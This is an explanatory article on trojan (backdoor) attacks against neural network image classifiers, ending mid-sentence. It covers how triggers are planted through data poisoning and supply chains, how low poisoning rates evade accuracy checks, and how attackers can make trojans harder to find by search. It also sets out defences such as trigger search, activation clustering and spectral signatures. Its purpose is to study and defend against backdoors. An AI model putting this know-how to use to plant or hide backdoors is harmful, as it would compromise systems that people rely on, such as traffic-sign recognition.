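# Trojan attacks on neural networks: detecting and mitigating them from the input domain

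## What a neural trojan is and where a defender can intervene

A neural trojan is a hidden behaviour in a neural network that makes it return an output chosen beforehand by an attacker, the target label, when the input contains a secret pattern, the trigger. The network otherwise works normally. Many researchers call this a backdoor. The first trojan attacks on neural networks date from 2017, and most of the work since then concerns image classifiers. Defences divide roughly into those that repair the network's weights and those that deal with its inputs by keeping poisoned examples out of training, searching for the trigger, recognising it when it arrives, or removing it.

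A car might have a camera and a classifier that sorts traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network acts on the next. The classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the total error over a set of labelled images as small as it can. That total doesn't distinguish between a pattern the owner wants the classifier to learn, such as a stop sign's eight red sides, and one that somebody planted. If a planted pattern makes the classifier label any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit, the sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label. When the sticker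 is on a stop sign, the car may drive through the junction without stopping.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a similar attack in *BadNets*. They used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. They pasted a trigger onto copies of training images, changed the labels, and trained a standard sign detector on the result. In the version closest to the example, they relabelled only stop signs as speed limits, so their figures do not cover every kind of sign. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took a single photograph, which the network labelled a speed limit with 95% confidence.

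### Two ways in

In data poisoning, the attacker contributes examples to a training set that somebody else will use. The attacker takes some images, applies the trigger and changes their labels to the target label. The attacker controls only these examples. *CBV* (2026), a paper on poisoning models that handle both images and text, describes the typical case, in which the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset on a public repository and doesn't know the architecture, parameters or training procedure of whoever downloads it. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. It has to stay low because the model's builder might otherwise notice. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research usually used a rate of 5% or less.

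For a trojan attack to work, somebody must show the trigger to the deployed model after the poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that trojans are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker delivers a finished model. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who lacks the computing power to train a network, so sends its design to an outside trainer and gets parameters back. The user accepts them only if the model reaches an agreed accuracy on a private set of test images. A malicious trainer has far more freedom than a data poisoner and can poison any share of the data, alter the training settings or write weights in directly. However, the trainer cannot change the network's design or see the user's test images. *BadNets* is both a supply-chain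 attack and a poisoning attack, since its malicious trainer works by poisoning the data, but NIST classifies it as poisoning.

A user can also get a trojan from a ready-made model. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the trojaned US network and retrains its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The trojan survived in a weaker form. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, while the same trigger lowered the accuracy of a counterpart without the trojan by only 2.5 points. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) considers a purchased face-recognition module for a locked door, which the vendor has trained to let in a spy. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also lists entry points further from the data, including software libraries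 and hardware. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which flipping a single bit in memory is enough to switch on a trojan after the model has gone into service.

### How a trojan differs from an adversarial example

Like a trojan's trigger, an adversarial example is a change to the input that makes a classifier err, and the two can look the same on a road sign. NIST's taxonomy includes an attack in which researchers fooled an unmodified road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. In this kind of attack, the attacker has to work out, from the network's internals or from many queries, which change will tip the image into another class, and that determines what the stickers look like. In a trojan attack, the attacker first picks the sticker, such as a flower or a plain square, and then changes the network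 to respond to it.

Gu and colleagues described adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They expected trojans to remain a threat even if those bugs were fixed, because neural networks normally function by recognising some property of an input and treating that input differently.

Trojan attacks differ reliably from adversarial examples in that they change the model. The number of inputs affected is a less reliable distinction. A trigger usually works on many inputs while an adversarial change fits just one, but NIST also records universal perturbations, which are single small patterns that make a clean network misclassify most images. In *BadNets*, the yellow square had only a modest effect on the clean sign detector, which still classified 82.0% of signs correctly with the square present. A trojaned version, trained to give a random wrong label whenever the square appeared,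 classified only 1.3% correctly.

### Two measures, and why ordinary testing misses a trojan

Benign accuracy (BA) is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the attacker's chosen output.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 clean signs, of which 400 are speed limits. A network without a trojan labels 935 of them correctly and the trojaned network labels 930 correctly, so the trojaned network's BA is 93.0%, half a percentage point lower. An attacker then puts the sticker on the other 600 signs, which are stop signs and warnings. If the trojaned network labels 570 of these as speed limits, the ASR is 570/600, or 95%. The 400 real speed limits are excluded because a network without a trojan would label most of them as speed limits too, and counting them would give it an ASR of nearly 40%.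 Khan and Abusaqer (2026) also exclude them in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. Abbasi and colleagues' formula covers the whole test set, so ASR figures from different papers are not always comparable.

BA averages over clean inputs, and the trojan does its work on inputs that are absent from the average. Let q be the share of test inputs with the trigger and a the accuracy on those inputs. Then

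measured accuracy = (1 − q) × BA + q × a.

In an ordinary test set, q is zero, so the second term vanishes however bad a is. Even if one sign in a thousand carried the sticker and the network misclassified every one, measured accuracy would fall only from 93.0% to 92.9%.

Khan and Abusaqer compared a trigger-based attack with random mislabelling. They stamped a white 3×3-pixel square on images of handwritten digits and clothing, relabelled those images, and trained three simple classifiers, none of them a neural network. With 20% of the digit images poisoned, logistic regression lost a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy on clean images and reached an ASR of 98.8%. When they gave 20% of the images random wrong labels and no trigger, the same model lost seven points. A defender who checked accuracy would therefore miss the trigger-based attack, even though they would notice the random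 mislabelling.

A trojan can still lower a network's accuracy on clean inputs. In *BadNets*, with the bomb as trigger, average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A class-by-class comparison with a clean network would have exposed that larger drop. But as Liu and colleagues pointed out, the buyer of a model has no clean network to compare it with. A wrong answer alone doesn't prove that a network has a trojan, because clean networks also make occasional mistakes.

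### How practical poisoning is now

Attacking with a fixed patch takes very little skill. At a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 400 images, Khan and Abusaqer got an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 96.7% on every model they tried. Their datasets are small and easy, and patch attacks can be harder on other datasets.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025) report success at a far lower poisoning rate in *The Eminence in Shadow*. Their attack reached an ASR above 90% in most of their tests with 0.01% of the training data poisoned, which is five pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images. The attacker first uses a substitute network to compute a faint pattern that moves triggered images into the thinly populated zone between classes, where a few examples with the target label can shift the boundary a long way. The paper reports that the *BadNets* patch needs a poisoning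 rate of 7% to pass 90%. Feng, Pu and colleagues were testing their own attack, and it reduced clean accuracy in some settings. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection with more classes, the convolutional networks lost between 2 and 8 points, which an owner who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice.

By contrast, results from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, suggest that some image triggers need a higher poisoning rate. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) re-tested image triggers that had done poorly at a rate of 1% and found consistently high ASR at about 5%. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three standard image triggers had an ASR of zero at 0.1%. That paper proposes a defence and, following earlier work, uses a poisoning rate of 50% in its main experiments. A malicious trainer could poison that much of the data,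 but somebody who uploads a few pictures to a public dataset could not. Success at 50% therefore doesn't show that a defence works against the uploader, who is the attacker most people worry about.

Getting a few examples into a training set is easier for an attacker than showing the trigger to a working camera. NIST considers that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. *FIGhost* (2025), on traffic-sign recognition, describes earlier digital triggers as fragile under real outdoor conditions. Researchers have therefore turned to stickers, traffic cones and laser points. A sticker affects every passing car until someone removes it, which is a drawback for the attacker.

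### Where a defender can step in

There are five points at which a defender can act, and they differ mostly in what the defender must have in hand.

| Point of intervention | What the defender does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Finds poisoned examples and drops them | The training set, often with some examples known to be clean |
| Training | Changes the procedure so that the network does not learn the trigger | The training set and control of the training run |
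| Finished model | Searches for a pattern that would act as a trigger, or for other signs of a trojan | Usually the weights and a few clean examples |
| Weight repair | Retrains or prunes the network so that the trigger loses its effect | Weights the defender may change, and clean examples |
| Incoming input | Rejects suspicious inputs, or alters all inputs to break any trigger | Often only queries to the model, plus some clean examples for calibration |

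The attacker's route determines which of the five points a defender can use. A company that trained its own sign classifier on scraped images can work at all five. A company that bought the classifier can use only the last three, and searching the training data would not help if the vendor wrote the trojan directly into the weights. A customer who sends images to a hosted model and gets labels back can act only on the input. The input is also the only place to stop a trojan that a flipped bit activates after all inspections are over, unless the owner also checks the hardware's integrity.

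Liu and colleagues tested three of these defences in 2017, using handwritten digits as legitimate inputs and printed 4s as triggers. Retraining cut the share of triggers that worked from over 99% to under 6% and lowered accuracy on legitimate digits from 98% to 96%, but the defender had to be able to rewrite the weights. A filter in front of the network caught 99.8% of triggers but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate inputs. The third defence passed every input through an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. This stopped about 90% of triggers from working and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, and the defender didn't need to know anything about the classifier. The test was tiny and the percentages are of historical interest, but the defences still differ in the access they require.

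Researchers describe access to a system with two terms from security testing. White-box access means seeing the architecture, the weights and perhaps the training data. Black-box access means submitting inputs and seeing outputs, and little else. NIST defines the terms for attackers, uses "gray-box" for the range in between, and counts among white-box attackers those who know which defence they face. Abbasi and colleagues apply the same terms to defenders. An attacker's access is independent of the defender's, and using the same terms for both can confuse a reader who moves between papers. The poisoner in *CBV* is a black-box attacker, while the victim who trains on the poisoned data has white-box access to everything. The positions are reversed when a vendor sells a sealed sign-recognition module, because the vendor knows every weight and the buyer can only submit pictures of signs and see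 the labels.

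## How input-space trojans are defined and where they lie in the input space

Any defence that works on inputs depends on what the trigger does to them. A yellow square on a stop sign overwrites a small group of pixels with fixed values and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Researchers describe this with two lists of numbers, each as long as the input. The mask m has a 1 wherever the trigger replaces a value and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern t holds the replacement values. Stamping the trigger on an input x gives

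T(x, m, t) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t,

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, took this formula from earlier defences, among them a method for finding triggers in finished models by Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019).

Take an input with only three values, x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), and a trigger that sets the third value to 0.9. The mask is m = (0, 0, 1) and the pattern is t = (0, 0, 0.9). The first two entries of t could be anything, because the mask multiplies them by zero. Then

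(1 − m) ⊙ x = (1, 1, 0) ⊙ (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) = (0.2, 0.7, 0)

m ⊙ t = (0, 0, 1) ⊙ (0, 0, 0.9) = (0, 0, 0.9)

and the triggered input is the sum, (0.2, 0.7, 0.9). A second input, (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.9). Stamping the trigger again changes nothing. It also destroys information, since nobody can tell from the triggered inputs that their third values used to be 0.4 and 0.5.

The three values can serve as coordinates in a room, with the third as the height. Stamping then moves each point straight up or down to a height of 0.9, so all triggered inputs lie on one horizontal plane. Wang, Ding and colleagues base their theory of trojans on the same picture.

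### Input-space and feature-space trojans

Many triggers are something other than a patch, such as a change of style or a slight warping of the whole image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, call a trojan input-space if its trigger is a static perturbation of the input, such as a yellow pad. They call it feature-space if the trigger is a feature of the input, such as an image style, and they include warps in this group.

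Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) had earlier given a more formal definition in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*. They call a trojan feature-space if Δ(T(x), x), the difference between the triggered input and the original, is not a constant. Their attack uses a sunset effect as the trigger. They trained a CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another, on 250 sunset pictures and a sample of ordinary ones until it could make any photograph look as if it had been taken at sunset. The network changes bright and dark photographs differently, so no fixed list of pixel values describes the trigger. The attacker keeps this network secret and launches the attack by running an image through it. In their tests, the classifiers assigned the target label to between 85% and 99.9% of the sunset images, depending on the classifier and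 dataset.

The trouble with this definition is that Cheng and colleagues never say what Δ is. The obvious reading is subtraction. For a patch, subtraction gives

T(x, m, t) − x = m ⊙ (t − x),

which depends on x. In the three-value example, the trigger adds 0.5 to the third value of one input and 0.4 to that of the other. On this reading the yellow square would be a feature-space trigger too. Cheng and colleagues do in fact list existing pixel-space attacks as instances of feature-space trojans, which fits the reading, but the definition then fails to separate a sticker from a sunset. The triggers it does leave out are those that add the same numbers to every input. One of these might add 0.3 to the third value, turning 0.4 into 0.7 and 0.5 into 0.8. Even that difference stops being constant when a pixel reaches its maximum brightness.

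"Static perturbation" is ambiguous in the same way, but Wang, Mei and colleagues give a more practical criterion. They point out that most trigger-search methods assume a mask and a pattern (m, t) can represent the trigger, and that feature-space attacks break this assumption. A trojan is therefore input-space if one fixed pair (m, t), with only zeros and ones in the mask, reproduces the trigger on every input. Unlike a sunset, a patch meets this criterion, because it writes the same values on every input even though the resulting change varies. The difference between the two definitions probably reflects loose wording more than a real dispute, since Shiqing Ma of Rutgers University is an author of both papers.

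Both definitions describe what the attacker does to the input, but the network may learn something simpler. When Cheng and colleagues first trained a classifier on sunset images, it learned their shared purplish colour, and a plain colour filter then set off the trojan just as well. ABS, a scanner that can search for simple filters as well as patches, found the trojan in five of nine networks. Cheng and colleagues then retrained the networks on images with the simple feature but correct labels, and repeated this until they could find no more simple features. After that, ABS found none of the nine trojans. So a trojan that is feature-space by the attacker's method can still have a simple trigger that a defender can find, unless the attacker removes it.

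### The trojan region and the proof that it is flat

Wang, Ding and colleagues published the first version of their theory in February 2022 and the final version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. They define the decision region of a label as the set of all inputs the network gives that label. The trojan region is the part of the target label's decision region that consists of exactly the triggered inputs.

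They then restrict the theory to an ideal kind of trojan. It is complete if its ASR is 100%, and precise if the network has no other triggers. (The first version has "accurate" in place of "precise". In the final version, a paragraph after the proof swaps the meanings of "complete" and "precise", so readers should follow the wording of the theorem.) According to the theorem, a complete and precise trojan has exactly one trojan region, which is the hyperplane

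Ax = b, with A = diag(m) and b = At.

diag(m) is a square table of numbers with the mask along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list by A keeps the values where the mask is 1 and sets the others to zero. The equation therefore gives one condition per input value. The value must equal the trigger's where the mask is 1, and it can be anything where the mask is 0, because the condition there is just 0 = 0. In the three-value example, the third value must be 0.9 and the other two can be anything.

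To prove that the triggered inputs are exactly the solutions of this equation, write the stamping formula as T(x) = (I − A)x + At, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Multiplying by A gives

A T(x) = (A − AA)x + AAt.

The mask A contains only zeros and ones, which equal their own squares, so AA = A. The term with x therefore vanishes and leaves At, which equals b, so every triggered input solves the equation.

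For the converse, suppose that some input z solves it, so that Az = b. Stamping the trigger on z gives

T(z) = z − Az + At = z − b + b = z.

Stamping leaves z unchanged, so z is its own triggered version. This completes the proof that the two sets are the same. If the trojan is complete, the whole set lies inside the target label's decision region.

These two steps don't depend on the network. The flat shape follows from the formula for stamping a patch, so the same set exists in the input space of a clean network, where its inputs have various labels. A trojaned network differs only in giving them all the target label, which the theorem derives from the assumption of completeness. This assumption is strong because an ASR of 100% on a test set covers a few thousand natural photographs, while the set Ax = b also contains random noise with a patch in the corner. A network could reach 100% on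 the test set and still give other labels to many of these inputs.

*Training with More Confidence* also includes an experiment on inputs with only two values. The trigger, (−, 0.6), leaves the first value alone and sets the second to 0.6. Wang, Ding and colleagues trained a five-layer network on such data at increasing poisoning rates. The theorem predicts that the trojan region is a horizontal line at height 0.6, and they present the experiment as empirical support. This case favours the theorem because poisoned examples can cover a line fairly densely, whereas no training set comes close to covering the possible backgrounds of a triggered photograph. Even a perfect line would show only that a small network can learn a region of this shape.

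### Whether piecewise-linear activations produce the region

The theorem describes the region but not how a network learns it, which Wang, Ding and colleagues attribute to activation functions. Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. The most common is ReLU, max(0, z), which returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. It is piecewise linear, with two straight pieces that meet at zero. If the sums in a layer are always positive, the layer uses only one piece and behaves like a linear function. Wang, Ding and colleagues argue that a trigger pushes neurons into this state, and that the linear behaviour lets the network form a hyperplane as a decision region.

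To test this, they trained one clean and one trojaned ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They trained the trojaned network with TrojanNet, a method that confines the trojan to known neurons. They recorded the sums reaching those neurons in both networks, with and without the trigger. The sums clustered above zero only in the trojaned network with the trigger present. They report the same pattern in other networks and other kinds of layer, including layers with smooth activation functions, and cite earlier work reporting that training pushes smooth functions into nearly linear regions. Their training method, NONE, uses this pattern to find suspicious neurons.

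The experiment is good evidence that a trigger can keep trojan neurons on one side of their activation function. However, the pattern may be cleaner than ordinary poisoning would produce, because the experiment confined the trojan to a few neurons, while a network trained on poisoned data can spread it across more.

The evidence for the causal claim is weaker. If every layer were linear, the target label's lead over another label would also be a linear function of the input. The inputs with a positive lead would then fill everything on one side of a boundary, and such a region is flat only at its edge. To get a thin region, a network has to combine pieces. For instance, the score

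s(z) = 1 − 10 × max(0, z − 0.9) − 10 × max(0, 0.9 − z)

is positive only when z is between 0.8 and 1.0. Replacing the tens with hundreds narrows that range to between 0.89 and 0.91. A smooth bell-shaped function centred on 0.9 would do the same job, so piecewise-linear functions are sufficient for a thin region but not necessary. The finding that networks with smooth activations also show the pattern widens its reach, but it also counts against piecewise linearity as the cause.

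A network could respond to a bright patch in a simpler way. Pixel values stop at 1.0, so a neuron that computes max(0, z − 0.8) is active only for values between 0.8 and 1.0 and needs no upper limit. It would be positive whenever the trigger was present and zero for most clean images. This could explain the measured pattern even if the network has no tendency to learn a hyperplane, but the experiment doesn't settle the question.

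### Where the theorem's premises fail

The objections in this part follow from the definitions and are not findings of Wang, Ding and colleagues. The algebra still holds, but the objections change how closely a real trojan can match it.

The triggered inputs form an affine subspace, a term that covers points, lines, planes and their counterparts in higher dimensions. Calling this set a hyperplane is usually wrong, because a hyperplane is defined by a single linear condition, as a line is in a plane or a plane is in a room. The equation Ax = b imposes one condition for every masked value. In the three-value example, a trigger that also fixed the second value at 0.3 would leave only a line. A colour image with 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue one. A 3×3 patch fixes 27 of them, leaving 3,045 free dimensions, whereas a hyperplane would have 3,071.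 Of the triggers that Wang, Ding and colleagues used, the single pixel on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, does produce a hyperplane, since a greyscale pixel has only one value.

A hyperplane divides a space in two, but a lower-dimensional affine subspace does not, just as a line does not divide a room. An argument about flat decision boundaries therefore doesn't carry over from a one-pixel trigger to a patch.

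A precise trojan is also impossible if "no other triggers" is read literally, because any pattern that includes the trigger is another trigger. If a yellow square works on every input, so does a yellow square next to a blue one, because images with both squares are a subset of the images with the yellow one. Cheng and colleagues make the related point that if patterns can be any size, every label has a trigger, because a pattern may cover the whole input. For example, a mask of all ones with a picture of a speed-limit sign as its pattern makes even a clean network classify any photograph as a speed-limit sign. Precision therefore has to mean, at the least, that no other small pattern is a trigger unless it contains the original one.

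Even this weaker condition fails, because the region has thickness. The networks in question are continuous functions, so a small enough change to an input changes the scores only slightly. Suppose that on every triggered input the target label leads its nearest rival by at least γ, and that moving the input by one unit of distance changes this lead by at most L. Replacing the pattern t with a slightly different t′ moves every triggered input by the same distance, ‖m ⊙ (t′ − t)‖, whatever the rest of the image contains. The target label therefore still wins on every input if

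‖m ⊙ (t′ − t)‖ < γ / L.

With a lead of 2 and an L of 10, every pattern within 0.2 of the original is also a complete trigger. If the trojan is complete, such a γ above zero always exists, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. A complete trojan in a continuous network therefore cannot be precise. Cheng and colleagues take the opposite view of an ideal trojan from Wang, Ding and colleagues. They call a trojan robust if the network still predicts the target label after any perturbation within a small ball around a triggered input, which requires the thickness that precision rules out.

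The argument doesn't establish how thick the region is, and γ / L might be smaller than the smallest brightness step that an image file can store. Cheng and colleagues took some measurements by applying randomized smoothing to a trojaned traffic-sign network. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. This gives a certified radius, a distance within which the vote provably cannot change. The radius was between 0.14 and 0.29 for inputs with a patch, depending on the noise level, and between 0.16 and 0.30 for inputs with the sunset trigger.

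If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.29 spread evenly over the 6,912 values of a 48×48 colour image changes each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Concentrated on 27 values, it changes each by about 14 steps. These figures describe the majority vote rather than the network itself, so they are only indirect evidence of the region's thickness. A certified radius is also a minimum, and the label may stay the same much further out in most directions.

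A more realistic picture of the trojan region is therefore a thick slab around an affine subspace, possibly with holes where the trigger fails. The network may also have learned to respond to only part of the patch, in which case the trigger depends on fewer input values than the attacker's mask covers, and the slab extends in more directions.

### Triggers that the formula fits badly

All of this assumes one patch in one place with one target label, but attackers can drop any of these conditions. Wang, Ding and colleagues tested their training method on several triggers that break them, including moving patches, blended images and warps, so the method may well help where the theorem doesn't apply.

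#### Blended watermarks

A blended trigger lays a faint image over the whole input. The formula still describes it if the mask can contain fractions. With m = 0.2 everywhere, each new value is 80% of the old value plus 20% of the pattern's. The proof no longer holds, because 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04, so AA is not equal to A. Where the pattern is white, with a value of 1, original values of 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The trigger restricts the value to the range from 0.2 to 1 but does not fix it.

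A low-contrast clean photograph can easily have all its values in the permitted ranges. It is then the triggered version of some other possible image, so a complete trojan would have to give it the target label even though nobody stamped it. Blended trojans can still work because they don't have to be complete. The network can respond to a faint resemblance to the watermark across thousands of pixels, which ordinary photographs rarely have by chance. But the equation Ax = b no longer describes the region, and stamping the trigger a second time changes the image again by making the watermark stronger.

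#### Patches that move

A 3×3 patch can sit in 900 positions on a 32×32 image. Each position has its own mask, so the triggered inputs form a union of 900 affine subspaces. The proof holds for each subspace separately, but the theorem's claim of a single region fails. The union isn't flat either, because averaging two images with the patch in different corners gives an image with two half-strength patches, which generally belongs to none of the 900 subspaces.

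Convolutional networks, the usual kind of image classifier, apply the same small filters at every position. An attacker can therefore expect a network to learn a patch whose position varies without training examples that show it in every place against every background. The pattern is still only 27 numbers, but a defender may miss it if their search assumes one fixed mask.

#### Targets that depend on the original label

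In a label-specific attack, the network might classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign, and a warning sign with the same sticker as a stop sign. The stamping formula hasn't changed, so the triggered inputs still form the set Ax = b. But the network assigns them different labels, so no single decision region contains them all. The definition of a trojan region doesn't apply here because it assumes a single target label.

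More importantly, the rest of the image now affects the label. Wang, Ding and colleagues note that the network must first work out the original label and then convert it. If a defender changed the background of a triggered image, the label would change too, as it would for a clean image. The attacker is limited in one way, because two images that differ only underneath the sticker become identical once it is on and must get the same label. This rarely matters for a small sticker in a corner, but it could for a large one over the sign's text.

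#### Warps

WaNet, which Wang, Mei and colleagues count as a feature-space attack, warps the image slightly. If the attacker uses the same warp every time, each new pixel value mixes nearby original values in fixed proportions. The trigger is then a fixed rule for changing the image, as a patch is. But no pair (m, t) can describe it, because the warp doesn't set pixels to fixed values.

A crude warp of the three-value input could replace the third value with the average of the second and third. The input (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) becomes (0.2, 0.7, 0.55), raising the third value by 0.15, while (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), lowering it by 0.2. If the second and third values are equal, the warp changes nothing, just as stretching a photograph of a blank wall leaves no trace. When the mixing can be undone, as it can here, every point in the unrestricted space is the warped version of some point.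 The network therefore has to recognise the traces that warping leaves in natural images, such as bent edges, because the warped inputs do not form a flat set.

Wang, Mei and colleagues list warping among the attacks that break the assumptions of earlier search methods. A fixed warp with linear mixing makes changes that are linear combinations of the input's own values. Cheng and colleagues suspected that such a trigger would be conspicuous and easy to defend against, but this doesn't hold for defences that look for a mask and a pattern.

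| Trigger | Values it fixes | Can the rest of the input change without affecting the label? | Set of triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in one place | The masked ones | Yes, if the trojan is complete | One affine subspace |
| Patch that moves | The patch's values, in a varying place | Yes, if the trojan is complete | A union of affine subspaces |
| Blended watermark | None | Partly, as long as the watermark remains recognisable | A box of permitted ranges |
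| Patch with label-specific targets | The masked ones | No | One affine subspace divided among labels |
| Fixed warp | None | Partly, but the image needs detail for the warp to leave a trace | All inputs, if the warp can be undone and values have no limits |
| Change of style | None | Partly, as long as the style remains | No general description |

### What a defender can use

A patch trigger with one target label fixes few input values, which is its most useful property for a defender. Reconstructing a 3×3 patch means finding 27 numbers and a position rather than 3,072 numbers. The small mask also keeps every image close to the trojan region. Stamping the patch on an image is the shortest way to reach the set Ax = b, because it changes only the values that have to change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this distance is at most √27, or about 5.2, while opposite corners of the input space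 are √3,072, or about 55, apart. A defender can therefore suspect a trojan when a label is this close to every image.

Even if a small change to any image is enough to make a network give it one particular label, the network may not have been attacked. Wang, Ding and colleagues describe natural trojans, in which a network trained on clean data learns a trigger because a strong pattern in the data happened to occur with one label. Such a network can have the same weakness.

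A defender can also use the network's insensitivity to the other 3,045 values. The defender keeps part of a suspicious image, replaces the rest with pieces of other images, and checks whether the label stays the same. A stop sign with the sticker should keep the label "speed limit" as long as the sticker remains, whereas a real speed-limit sign should lose that label once most of the sign has been replaced. This check only requires querying the model, but it fails against a label-specific trojan.

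Searching for a trigger is feasible because the region is thick, meaning that patterns near the exact trigger also work. Trial and error could not find the exact trigger, since 27 values with 256 brightness levels each allow about 10^65 patterns. But the target label's score often rises as a candidate approaches the trigger, so a defender with white-box access can adjust the candidate to raise the score and stop once it is close enough to work.

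The same thickness makes triggers harder to disable by altering inputs, since a patch may stay well within the region after a little noise or blurring. An attacker who controls training can make the region thinner by adding correctly labelled images that contain slightly wrong versions of the trigger. That would make the trojan harder to find by searching, but also less reliable on a real road sign, where dirt and changing light alter the sticker's colours.

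## Removing poisoned inputs during training

A company that trains a sign classifier on images from the web controls the training run but not the images. It doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned them, which target label an attacker may have chosen or what the trigger looks like. But it can monitor how the network responds to each training image and remove the suspicious ones. Training-time defences assume that the attacker can poison the data but doesn't control the training.

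Sorting images by their raw pixels is a poor way to find the poisoned ones. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits and sorted the images into two groups by their raw pixels. Only 58.6% ended up in the right group. Filters therefore usually compare images by their representations, the lists of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for each image.

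### Filters that look for a separate group

Chen and colleagues proposed activation clustering, in which the defender first trains a network on the untrusted data. The defender then collects the network's representations of all images that get the same label, compresses each to about ten numbers, and splits them into two clusters. Chen and colleagues assume that the network labels a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit" for different reasons, so their representations lie apart. Because clean data also splits into two clusters, the defender checks a cluster by training a new network without it and having that network classify the removed images. If the new network mostly gives them one other label, such as "stop sign", the cluster is probably poisoned. The clustering separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy and made no mistakes on US traffic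 signs with a sticker as trigger. However, the sign tests used poisoning rates of 15% and 33% within a class, because Chen and colleagues could not plant the trojan at 10% or less.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers instead of clusters. For each label, they subtract the average representation from every image's representation and find the direction v in which the results vary most. An image's outlier score is the square of its position along v. They remove the images with the highest scores and retrain the network from scratch. The method assumes that the poisoned images lie so far from the clean ones that they largely determine v. If ε is the poisoned share of the label's images and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that it is enough for the two averages to satisfy

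‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

There is then a cut-off score that fewer than a share ε of the clean images score above and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned images score below. The averages must be about 11σ apart at ε = 5% and about 77σ apart at ε = 0.1%. The poisoned share is roughly 0.1% in the attack by Feng, Pu and colleagues, if its five images are added to the 5,000 that CIFAR-10 has for one label. The guarantee is therefore harder to obtain for small attacks, though the method could still catch them, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

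In tests on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images, Tran and colleagues usually removed all or nearly all of them. Their worst ResNet result left 57 of 250 in the training set, but the retrained network had an attack success rate of 2.0%. The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every label. With a limit of 250, it discards 3,750 images across the ten labels, at least 3,500 of them clean, but accuracy hardly fell in the tests.

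Both filters depend on a difference between poisoned and clean inputs, which an attacker can reduce. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with plausible labels and no visible trigger. In its test of spectral signatures, 100 of the 800 images with the target label were poisoned this way. The defender knew which label to check and flagged 135 images, but in most of the class pairs tested, none of the flagged images was poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports poor separation between poisoned and clean images for a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, although Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poisoned images in similar attacks.

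### Interfering with what the network learns

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a method from 2021, uses learning speed to find poisoned examples. In the first few epochs, or passes through the data, the error on poisoned examples usually falls much faster than on clean ones. ABL isolates a small set of examples with the lowest error and then trains the network to unlearn the link between them and their label. The method assumes that the trojan is easier to learn than the real task, which is doubtful for a label-specific trojan because it builds on the real task. When *Training with More Confidence* tested ABL against such an attack on German traffic signs, the attack success rate was still 93.93%.

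DP-SGD, a training algorithm developed to protect privacy, caps each example's influence on the weights at every step and adds random noise. Its use as a defence relies on the assumption that poisoned examples need an unusually strong influence to plant a trojan. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) plotted the decision regions of a small network with two input values and found that training with DP-SGD broke up the trojan region but also made the network misclassify many clean points.

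### How NONE works

NONE, short for "non-linearity", is the training method that Wang, Ding and colleagues built on their theory that a patch trojan corresponds to a flat region of the input space. It combines a filter with changes to the weights:

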